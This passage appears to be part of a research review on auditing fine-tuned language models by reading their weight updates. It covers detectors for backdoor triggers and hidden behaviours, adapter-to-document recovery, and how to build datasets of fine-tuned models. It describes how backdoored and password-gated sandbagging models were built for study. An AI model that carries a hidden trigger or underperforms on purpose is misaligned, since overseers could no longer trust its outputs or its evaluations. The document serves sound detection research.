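The strongest result in the table, from *blessed_run_2* (ceselder, 2026), is probably too high because ceselder chose the version of the model with the best balance of scores on three test sets, including AuditBench. The versions were saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, in which another language model rewarded accurate answers. By the end of the training run, the share of backdoored models whose trigger the trained model recovered had fallen from 60% to 35%. The model card also gives separate scores for the four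 kinds of AuditBench model. Their average, 55.4%, is consistent with the share of right answers but not with the figure of 78.6%.

Even so, 56.0% is so far above the other results for the same base model that differences in questions and grading seem unlikely to explain the gap. It therefore seems possible to identify many of these hidden behaviours from the weight update alone, at least for adapters with a known root.

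### How many adapters a LoRAcle needs

The workshop paper reports that performance improves smoothly as the training set grows to 100,000 adapters, and that going further may require changes to the method. A smaller experiment in *loracle-ablation-N2500-loras* compares five LoRAcles for Qwen3-14B trained on 2,500 to 25,000 adapters. The last four columns of the table give the percentage of correct answers.

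| Training adapters | Steps | Questions per adapter | AuditBench | Other unfamiliar models | Backdoor triggers | Average of four test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 625 | 2 | 4.8 | 10.5 | 15.0 | 12.36 |
| 5,000 | 1,250 | 2 | 8.3 | 12.7 | 8.8 | 11.41 |
| 7,500 | 1,875 | 2 | 7.1 | 14.1 | 8.8 | 11.45 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 2 | 8.9 | 15.6 | 6.2 | 12.28 |
| 25,000 | 3,125 | 1 | 9.8 | 16.8 | 6.2 | 13.64 |

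Ten times as many adapters raised the average by only 1.28 points. The AuditBench score fell from 8.3% to 7.1% between 5,000 and 7,500 adapters, which contradicts the card's description of those results as "cleanly monotonic". Only the scores on the other unfamiliar models rose at every step. The ability to recover triggers declined, but that test used only 20 models, so it is noisy.

According to the card, only the number of adapters varied, but the step counts suggest that the number of questions per adapter did too. At eight questions per step, the four smaller runs had two questions per adapter and the largest had one. If a second question about the same adapter is useful, the last row understates the benefit of having more adapters. But the total number of questions also rose from 5,000 to 25,000, so some of the gains may come from longer training. Giving every run the same total number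 of questions would show how much of the gain comes from having more adapters.

How researchers make the training adapters can matter more than how many they make. In *LoRAcle KL-distill N=11k* (ceselder), each adapter teaches the base model to act as a certain person. Researchers ordinarily make such an adapter by telling a language model to act as that person, then training the adapter to reproduce its responses word for word. Distillation instead trains the adapter to match the probabilities that the language model gave to its 20 most likely choices for each word. These probabilities contain more information about the person than the chosen word does.

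With ordinary training, the share of AuditBench models with at least one right answer fell from 59.4% with 1,000 adapters to 52.3% with 11,000. With distillation, it rose from 67.0% with 1,000 adapters to 70.1% with 5,000 and 72.8% with 11,000. The distillation runs also differed in the number of questions per adapter. *LoRAcle KL-distill N1k* lists three for the smallest run, and ceselder's *LoRAcle KL-distill N5k* lists one for the 5,000-adapter run. At 11,000 adapters, distillation scored about 20 points higher than ordinary training, a much larger difference than distillation's gain from adding adapters.

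A LoRAcle may also need new training data for a new kind of adapter. In *LoL LoRAcle v1*, ceselder further trained a LoRAcle that had been trained on documents, using 1,130 adapters for language tasks such as translation and classification. The loss on held-out data fell from 4.09 to 1.32. Part of this drop probably comes from learning what the new answers look like. A shuffled-token test before and after the extra training would show how much came from reading the weights better.

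### False reports and missed changes

Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure how often a method reports a behaviour that isn't there. An auditor looking through ordinary models would also need to know that rate.

Shenoy and colleagues report that an introspection adapter often makes a model claim one of the behaviours in the training data even when the model has none of them, especially when it is the base model itself. Asking about specific behaviours may partly solve this problem. After training that included yes-or-no questions, an adapter was right more than 90% of the time about whether a model had a given behaviour. An auditor could use such questions to check a free-form description, though they only help once someone has suggested the right behaviour.

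Introspection adapters can also miss behaviours that the base model already had. One test used two AuditBench models, each as the base for a new set of fine-tuned models. The adapter trained on each set revealed the original hidden behaviour in 8% to 10% of answers, compared with 22% to 26% when the behaviour was added after the adapter's training. A LoRAcle would have even less information about such behaviours, because its input contains only the changes made to the base model.

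LoRAcles also invent behaviours. According to the workshop paper, they currently find only the most noticeable changes, so they are less useful for models with broad fine-tuning, which may have changed in hundreds of ways. None of ceselder's LoRAcles of this type detected that a model had become generally misaligned after training on financial data. An answer that lists no harmful behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

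### Recovering whole documents from adapters

In November 2026, Swadha, Shekar and colleagues tried to recover whole documents rather than short descriptions in *From LoRA to Language*. The documents were "skills", instructions of a few hundred to a few thousand words that teach a language model how to handle a type of task. An adapter can replace a skill, but nobody can then read or edit the instructions.

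The group tested several ways of recovering the document from adapters for Qwen3-8B, using 37 test skills. They measured what share of the original's key instructions each recovered document contained, and repeated the test with an adapter for a different skill.

| Method | Runs the adapter | Right adapter | Wrong adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the most similar training document | No | 26.9% | – |
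| Write from keywords and similar instructions found using the weights | No | 22.3% | 1.6% |
| Write from a learned encoding of all the weights | No | 22.7% | 22.5% |
| Train a writer on top of the adapted model | Yes | 38.7% | 1.5% |
| The same, with keywords and similar instructions | Yes | 43.7% | 1.3% |

The learned encoding scores almost the same with the wrong adapter (last column), so its documents contain only what is common to many skills. Its score with the right adapter is still as good as those of the other weight-only methods. The right adapter lowered its loss by 0.001 per token, or about one bit for a document of 1,000 tokens, while naming one of the 11,000 training skills would take 13.4 bits.

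The weights contained more information than that, since another encoder, trained to match adapters with documents, chose the right document from 237 candidates for all 37 skills. The difficulty was turning the weights into text. Adapters for different skills are also very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88 between their updates, so a metanetwork has to detect small differences between them.

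The loss difference Swadha's group measured is the same quantity as the gap in the shuffled-token test, which was about 0.87 for the Qwen3-Coder LoRAcle. That LoRAcle evidently uses the weights far more than the learned encoding did, though its short answers are easier to predict than whole documents. The group did not test a LoRAcle, so its results don't show that every method of reading weights will do worse than running the adapter.

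The earlier adapters all came from a process closely tied to the skill's text. The group then trained adapters only on responses that the base model had given with the skill in its prompt, so the instructions never appeared in the training text. These adapters provided 47% to 58% of the skill's benefit on new tasks, but the trained writers recovered only 1% to 2% of its instructions. A writer trained on 45 such adapters still recovered only about 7%. This result is more realistic because most adapters learn from examples of behaviour.

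For such adapters, the group had a language model run the base and adapted models side by side and describe how they differed. One adapter raised the share of games won in ALFWorld, a text-based household game, from about 25% to 81%. Giving the description of this adapter to the base model recovered 58% of the gain. But a good description of household tasks evidently doesn't have to come from the adapter, since one written using an adapter for a different task recovered 48%. In another version, the writer could revise its description after seeing how many games it won. The writer then did slightly better without any adapter (75%) than with the right one (71%).

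The adapter helped more when it had learned something nobody could have guessed. One adapter converted commands for running software into configuration files, following arbitrary conventions. Descriptions based on it led to exactly the right output 21.2% of the time, while those based on a wrong adapter never did. Two ALFWorld adapters were also trained to add a pointless step at a certain moment in each game. Descriptions based on these adapters included the right step in 10 of 12 attempts, while those based only on the base model or expert games never mentioned it.

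## Choices in building a dataset of fine-tuned models

A dataset of fine-tuned models supports only the studies its builders planned for, because adding a missing root or training method later requires fine-tuning more models. The table compares the main collections.

| Dataset | Models | Roots | Label | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-J classifiers (Horwitz and colleagues) | 4,000 | 4 | Which 50 of 100 image classes | All weights |
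| Model-J image generators (same group) | 10,000 | 1 | One of 200 or 1,000 object classes | LoRA, rank 16 |
| ViT-S/16 zoo (Kalogeropoulos and colleagues) | 728 | 5 pre-trained models | Accuracy, robustness | All weights |
| Varying ViT zoo (same group) | 1,015 | Parts of 8 pre-trained models | Accuracy, robustness | All weights |
| Vision transformer zoo of Falk's group | 240 | 10 | Accuracy, training settings | All weights |
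| weights2weights faces (used by Grävinghoff and colleagues) | 64,974 | 1 | 40 facial attributes | LoRA, rank 1 |
| ImageNet concepts of Duszenko and Bielak | 100,000 | 1 | 264 concepts in 10 categories | LoRA, rank 1 |
| W2T collections (Han and colleagues) | 51,965 | 2 | Emotions, accuracy, facial and bird attributes | LoRA |
| Diff Interpretation Tuning (Goel and colleagues) | 4,760 and 8,860 | 1 at a time | Hidden topic or news event | LoRA |
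| Introspection adapters (Shenoy and colleagues) | 682 | 1 at a time | Behaviour, in words | LoRA |
| *LoRAcles* | About 28,000 | 1 at a time | Questions and answers about training documents | LoRA |

None of these collections has more than ten roots, and the largest have only one or two. The image generators are less varied than they appear in the table. The face adapters modify a community fine-tune of Stable Diffusion 1.5, so they belong to the same model tree as Model-J's generators, the ImageNet concepts and W2T's image adapters. Together these collections hold well over 180,000 adapters from this one tree, so agreement among them is not evidence that a result holds for other trees.

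### Roots and models per root

Experiments support including many models from each root if the metanetwork will only read descendants of known roots, since adding models from the same tree raised accuracy and adding other trees lowered it. No experiment has established the minimum number needed per root. The linear metanetwork in the controlled experiments learned from 350 models of one tree, and ProbeX from about 700.

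The number of examples of each label matters as well as the number of models. If each of 700 models learns a random half of 100 classes, every class has about 350 models that learned it and 350 that did not. If each model learned only one class, 350 examples of every class would require 35,000 models. But teaching each model many classes weakens the signal for each one. Rare labels need larger collections. Only 2.5% of the face adapters represent bald people, which would give about 18 examples among 700. None represents a person wearing a hat, so Grävinghoff's group had to drop that attribute.

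Four starting models were too few for predicting the properties of models from unfamiliar roots in the experiment by Kalogeropoulos's group, and nobody has measured how many would be enough. Fine-tuning existing public models takes the least compute of any way to add roots, but some of those models may be related. Three of the eight starting models in the Varying ViT zoo were trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, and two of those were then trained on the smaller ImageNet-1k. If these three share an ancestor, they belong to one tree, and holding out only one of them makes the test too easy.

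Public transformers of different sizes often come from different pre-training recipes, so a metanetwork could fail to separate the effects of size and recipe. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues avoided this by cutting every size from the same eight models. They fine-tuned each of 59 smaller architectures twice from every starting model, and each of nine larger ones once.

### Training settings that do not reveal the label

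Weights reveal training settings easily, so any link between a setting and the label can produce a false success. Suppose a researcher wants to detect models that have learned to recognise dogs, and chooses learning rates separately for models with and without dogs:

| | High learning rate | Low learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Learned dogs | 450 | 50 |
| Did not learn dogs | 50 | 450 |

A higher learning rate usually moves the weights further from the root. Suppose this distance perfectly separates the two learning rates here, and the metanetwork uses only the distance, predicting "dogs" whenever it is large. It is right for 900 of the 1,000 models. Its accuracy on a random held-out set will also be about 90%, because the test models have the same imbalance. On new models whose learning rates are unrelated to the "dogs" label, its accuracy falls to 50%.

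Two checks would expose the problem. A predictor given only the learning rate would also score 90%, and the metanetwork would make the same prediction for every model with a high learning rate.

Horwitz and colleagues avoided such links by drawing the settings for each Model-J model uniformly at random from these options:

| Setting | Classifiers | Stable Diffusion adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, in units of 0.00001 | 3, 5, 7, 9, 10, 30 or 50 | The same |
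| Learning-rate schedule | Linear, cosine, cosine with restarts, constant, or constant with warm-up | Not listed |
| Weight decay | 0.005, 0.007, 0.009, 0.01, 0.03 or 0.05 | Not listed |
| Length of training | 2 to 9 epochs | 450 to 700 steps |
| Random cropping | On or off | On or off |
| Random flipping | On or off | Not listed |
| Batch size | 64 | 1 |

The schedule determines how the learning rate changes during training, and weight decay pulls weights towards zero. The classifier options allow 7 × 5 × 6 × 8 × 2 × 2 = 6,720 combinations. With 1,000 models per root, about 86% should have a combination that no other model from the same root shares. The learning rate multiplied by the number of epochs, a rough guide to how far training can move the weights, varies by a factor of 75. A metanetwork trained on these models has to find the classes despite large differences in the size of the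 update.

Training every model with the same settings would also remove the link, but the metanetwork might then fail on models trained with other settings. The *LoRAcles* models fall between these extremes, with learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.001 and one to three epochs of training.

Random draws still leave small correlations by chance. With 1,000 models, the correlation between a label and an unrelated setting is typically about 0.03, but with 40 models it is about 0.16. For yes-or-no labels, a builder can remove these correlations by training models in matched pairs, like the backdoored networks and their clean counterparts.

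No study has compared metanetworks trained on randomised and on fixed settings. Randomising is therefore a convention, although the reasoning behind it is strong.

### Superficial cues in behavioural data

Training text can also give the label away. Suppose a model learns to pick the cheapest home from responses that state this rule. An introspection adapter could then get the description right just by making the model repeat a memorised sentence. Shenoy and colleagues used different controls for different kinds of behaviour:

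- For simple decision rules, a language model rewrote the responses to remove any mention of the rule, while keeping the answer and the reasoning.
- For rare quirks, the group removed responses that mentioned the behaviour explicitly. Only 6% to 15% of each model's 10,000 examples showed the quirk, and the rest were ordinary conversations.
- For backdoors, each model had 1,500 to 2,000 examples with its own trigger and 1,000 with normal responses to wrong triggers. Half of the wrong triggers were unused elsewhere, and half came from ten other backdoored models.
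- For sandbagging, a quarter of the examples were wrong answers in one subject with no password or a false one. Another quarter were right answers in that subject with the real password. The remaining half were right answers in other subjects, with or without a password.

Because the training data includes wrong triggers, an unusual prompt alone does not predict the odd behaviour, so a backdoored model must learn its own trigger. Similarly, the subject alone does not predict when a sandbagging model should fail.

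The dataset still contains some cues that a metanetwork could use as shortcuts. The wrong answers in the sandbagging data came from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights and the right ones from the much stronger Claude Haiku 4.5, so the two may differ in style as well as correctness. The amount of training also varies by category. Models with decision rules were trained on 450 to 1,000 examples, a tenth or less of the number used for rare quirks. If the amount of training affects the size of the weight update, a metanetwork could use that size to guess the category, which would narrow down the behaviour.

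Harmfulness is also a cue to a model's category, because every model in the benign role-play category is harmless. Shenoy's group suggest breaking this link by mixing harmful and harmless behaviours within each category, or by using many more categories with fewer models in each.

The group did not train an adapter on data without the controls, so it has not measured their benefit. Including controls, like randomising settings, is a sensible convention.

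### Full fine-tuning or LoRA

Full fine-tuning and LoRA can teach a model the same task but change its weights differently. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) compared the directions and strengths (singular vectors and singular values) of weight matrices before and after fine-tuning. They found that full fine-tuning made small changes to the existing directions and strengths, while LoRA added strong new directions unlike any of the original ones, which they call intruder dimensions. LoRA, unlike full fine-tuning, put many intruder dimensions among the ten strongest directions.

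In an invented example, a matrix has six directions with strengths 5, 3, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A LoRA update adds a component of strength 4 along an equal mixture of the four weakest. The second-strongest direction of the new matrix has a strength of about 4.25 and a cosine similarity of at most about 0.5 to each original direction, so a small adjustment of a single original direction would not produce it.

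Shuttleworth and colleagues also found that weakening the intruder dimensions after training made a model better at predicting pre-training text, with little loss on the new task. So part of what makes a LoRA update stand out may have little to do with what the model learned. A metanetwork trained only on LoRA models could learn to rely on these strong directions and then fail on fully fine-tuned models, though nobody has tested this directly. The adapter from Goel's group did work on fully fine-tuned models after training on rank-1 updates, but it runs the model instead of reading its weights.

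In public repositories, full fine-tuning is common for image classifiers, while recent language models and image generators mostly use LoRA. This supports using the method common for the kind of model the dataset is intended to cover. To measure the effect of the method itself, a builder can fine-tune the same root model on the same data with both methods.

LoRA datasets involve two further choices. The first is whether to mix ranks, since a metanetwork with a fixed input size needs some adjustment to take adapters of several ranks. Grävinghoff's group found no public collection of rank-2 face adapters to match the rank-1 set, so they trained their own and padded the inputs to a common format. The second is whether to start every adapter from the same random values of the factors A and B. Han and colleagues warn that a metanetwork may fit the particular factors instead of the update they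 represent. If all the adapters share a starting point, this mistake could go unnoticed until the metanetwork is used on other people's adapters. Using a new seed for each adapter avoids this.

### Models that are too easy to read

Researchers usually give each model a narrow set of examples, so that its label is clear. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that such training leaves an unusually strong signal. They studied 33 language models with implanted false facts, harmful advice, a hidden preference or a secret word. They ran each model and its unmodified version on 10,000 random texts unrelated to the fine-tuning data, and recorded the internal vectors (activations) halfway through the network. For each of the first five tokens of a text, they calculated the average difference

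δⱼ = mean(hⱼ,fine-tuned − hⱼ,original),

where hⱼ is the vector at token j. One tool translated these differences into related words. For a model trained on false facts about baking, it gave words such as "culinary". The group also added the differences to the model's activations while it wrote, which produced text resembling the fine-tuning data.

A language model acting as an investigator used these results to work out what each model had learned. With five further questions to the models, it identified the general subject for 91% of them. An investigator that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. For detailed descriptions, the rates were 30% and 1%.

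To find the cause, Minder's group removed the direction of the average difference from the fine-tuned models. The models then predicted the fine-tuning data less well, but two of the three tested predicted ordinary text better. This suggests overfitting. When every training example shares one subject, a model can reduce its error by becoming biased towards that subject on any input.

Mixing in unrelated text weakened the signal. Adding 4,000 ordinary texts to 40,000 fine-tuning examples reduced it significantly, and with equal amounts of each, the investigator no longer reliably identified even the general subject. But the mixing also made the models learn the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B.

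These experiments measured activations, so they do not show how much harder mixed training data would make the task for a metanetwork that reads weights. But weight changes cause the activation differences, so a metanetwork probably benefits from the same overfitting. A dataset should therefore include several levels of dilution, such as no unrelated data, an equal amount and ten times as much, and researchers should report a score for each. Shenoy's group partly did this by mixing 85% to 94% ordinary conversations into the training data for its rare quirks, and *LoRAcles* partly did it by training some adapters on up to 22 documents on different subjects.

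### One generation or several

Most datasets contain only models fine-tuned directly from a root. Repository records support this choice for image classifiers, because nearly all public vision models with a declared parent are one step from their root. The choice is less realistic for language models, which often go through several generations of fine-tuning. Model-J's generators span versions 1.2 to 1.5 of Stable Diffusion, but no study has tested whether including several generations improves a metanetwork's predictions.

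With several generations, the builder has to decide what the label describes. If a model learns medical text and its child then learns computer code, the child's weights differ from the root's by

Δ = Δ_medical + Δ_code.

When a model has been fine-tuned twice, subtracting its parent's weights leaves only the second update, while subtracting the root's weights leaves both. If only the root's weights are available to the metanetwork, the label should therefore include both subjects. The sum of two rank-16 LoRA updates can have rank 32, so the form of the input can change too.

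Later training may hide earlier training. Minder and colleagues repeated part of their experiment using the original pre-trained model as the reference instead of its chat version, so the difference included all the chat training as well as the false facts. The investigator was still about as good at identifying the false facts, so a narrow final stage can dominate a much broader earlier one. Shuttleworth and colleagues report that repeated LoRA training also leaves its own marks, because intruder dimensions accumulate from one round to the next.

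A reasonable compromise is to train on models fine-tuned once and add a small test set of models fine-tuned again from those, with separate scores for what was learned in each round of fine-tuning.

### Models that learned too little

If a model has not learned its task, its weights cannot contain much information about that task. Experiments on small networks are consistent with this but do not establish the minimum accuracy a model needs. Failure to learn the task may also explain the low scores on the emotion adapters for W2T, each of which learned from a single text.

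Shenoy's group provides the most direct evidence, having compared introspection adapters trained with and without the rare-quirk models that never showed their quirk in tests. Removing these models made no clear difference, so a few such models in the training set seem harmless. In a test set, though, a model that never shows its supposed behaviour makes the score hard to interpret. A builder should measure every model's performance and report results for weak models separately.

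Deleting failed models can also bring back the link between settings and labels. Suppose learning rates are assigned at random, but the builder removes half of the high-rate dog models because they fail to learn. Dog models then make up a third of the remaining high-rate models but still half of the low-rate ones, so the learning rate again helps predict the label. Kalogeropoulos's group discarded only models with invalid weights from the Varying ViT zoo, which removed one of 1,016 models.

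### Records to keep

With complete records of each model, later researchers can define labels that the dataset's builders did not think of. In the *LoRAcles* data, each entry gives the adapter's training documents, their categories, the learning rate and the number of epochs. Anyone can use these to write new questions or to check whether adapters trained on some subjects had higher learning rates. *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*, by Schürholt and colleagues, documents training states and measurements of the loss around the final weights, which can also serve as labels.

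For fine-tuned models, useful records include:

- the exact root and immediate parent, with a copy of their weights in case the originals disappear;
- the identity and order of the training examples, including any unrelated data;
- all training settings, the random seed and the software version;
- for LoRA, the rank, the scaling factor and the matrices it changes;
- the final performance on each class or behaviour;
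- any group the model belongs to, such as a person, a pair of twins or a training run.

Researchers need to know which models belong to the same group to decide how to split the data. Without a record of which person each face adapter represents, they could not keep all of one person's adapters on the same side of the split. The recommendation to keep such records is based on observation, mainly that public models often lack them.

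### Separate tests and their baselines

Experiments strongly support testing on each kind of unfamiliar model separately, because a single random split would have missed two failures. Backdoor detectors that were nearly perfect on familiar attacks sometimes failed on new ones, and Diff Interpretation Tuning worked on new topics but not on a new kind of training.

| Test | What to keep out of training | Baselines |
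|---|---|---|
| Unseen models | Whole training runs, with all their snapshots | Layer statistics; training settings alone |
| Unseen classes | Every model that learned a reserved class | Layer statistics matched to the same class names |
| Unseen behaviours | Every model in one category of behaviour | Answers based on another model's weights; an investigator that can only chat |
| Unseen training methods | Every model trained with one method, such as LoRA | Size of the update alone |
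| Unseen roots | Every descendant of one root and of any related root | Average label; size of the update alone |

The unseen-class test requires that no model in the metanetwork's training set has learned the reserved class. If only the label is removed, the metanetwork still trains on weights that the class affected. The metanetwork also needs an output that can represent new classes, such as a vector that can be compared with text embeddings.

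Each test should change only one thing, as far as possible. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues balanced the starting models across their splits so that a test of new architectures would not also test new starting models. Behavioural tests also need models with no unusual behaviour, to measure false positives. Shenoy's group had no suitable harmless models based on Llama 3.3 70B to use as controls in their sandbagging test, which is one reason the result is hard to interpret.

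The test set also has to be large enough. If a metanetwork is right about 80 of 100 models, its true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 72% to 88%. For estimating accuracy on unseen roots, the number of held-out roots matters more than the number of models, because a thousand descendants of one root give a precise estimate for that root but little evidence about others.

### Storage

A ViT-B, a common size of vision transformer, has 86 million weights. At four bytes each, the weights take up 344 MB, so 3,000 fully fine-tuned copies need about 1 TB. Saving several snapshots of each model during training multiplies the total. The 728 models in the ViT-S/16 zoo have only 21.7 million weights each, but with five snapshots per model, the collection takes up about 316 GB. Snapshots are useful for studying training, but five from one run are much less informative than five separate models.

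LoRA needs far less space. A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 weights, while a rank-16 adapter for it has 16 × (768 + 768) = 24,576, or 24 times fewer. Adapters for the four attention matrices in each of the transformer's 12 blocks would take 4.7 MB per model, or about 14 GB for 3,000 models.

Storing two bytes per weight halves the space for full models but can erase small updates. In float16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers around 0.05 are about 0.00003 apart, so rounding can remove a change of 0.00001. Saving the root once at full precision and each model's difference from it in 16 bits avoids most of this loss, because float16 represents small numbers more finely.

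### A worked specification

Suppose a group wants to predict which CIFAR-100 classes a fully fine-tuned ViT-B has learned, and to test whether the predictions hold for new roots. It has about 1 TB of storage, enough for 3,000 full models.

| Choice | Specification | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Roots | Seven public models with no known common ancestor | Observation that four starting models were too few; seven is a compromise |
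| Models per root | 400, of which 280 are for training, 40 for validation and 80 for testing | Experiments show that more models from one tree help; the number depends on the budget |
| Label | A random 40 of 80 classes for each model | Experiments on Model-J, which used 50 of 100 |
| Unseen classes | 100 extra models that learn some of the other 20 classes | Experiments show that known and unseen classes can give different results |
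| Training settings | Model-J's ranges, drawn independently of the classes | Convention |
| Method | Full fine-tuning, plus 100 LoRA models paired with test models | Observation of common practice; experiments on singular vectors |
| Generations | One, plus 100 grandchildren for testing | Observation of public vision models |
| Failed runs | Keep all with valid weights, and record their accuracy | One experiment on language models |

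The main set has 2,800 models. The 100 models for unseen classes and the 100 grandchildren bring the total to 3,000 full models, which take up 1.03 TB. The LoRA models add less than 1 GB. The metanetwork should not receive the classifier's final layer, because if that layer had one output for each possible class, the outputs for unused classes alone could reveal the answer.

For familiar roots, the group trains one expert per root on 280 models. For unfamiliar roots, it trains a shared metanetwork on 1,680 models from six roots and tests it on the seventh, holding out each root in turn. The difference between the shared metanetwork's score and that of the held-out root's own expert shows how much accuracy is lost without labelled models from that root.

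The main trade-off is between the number of roots and the number of models per root. Four roots with 700 models each would give every expert 490 training models, instead of 280 with seven roots, and probably make it more accurate, but would allow only four tests on an unfamiliar root. If accuracy varies between roots with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average over four roots has a standard error of about 5 points, compared with 3.8 for seven. Twenty-eight roots with 100 models each would reduce the standard error to 1.9, but the group would probably have to pre-train many of the roots itself, and 70 training models per root would be too few to train a good expert.

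The unseen-class test may fail, because Horwitz's group could not match image classifiers to the names of unseen classes in preliminary experiments. A group interested only in familiar classes could use all 100 classes and replace the test's 100 models with more training examples. To study hidden behaviours instead, the group would need language models, and LoRA would let it store thousands of them in the same space. Most of the work would then be writing and checking the training conversations.
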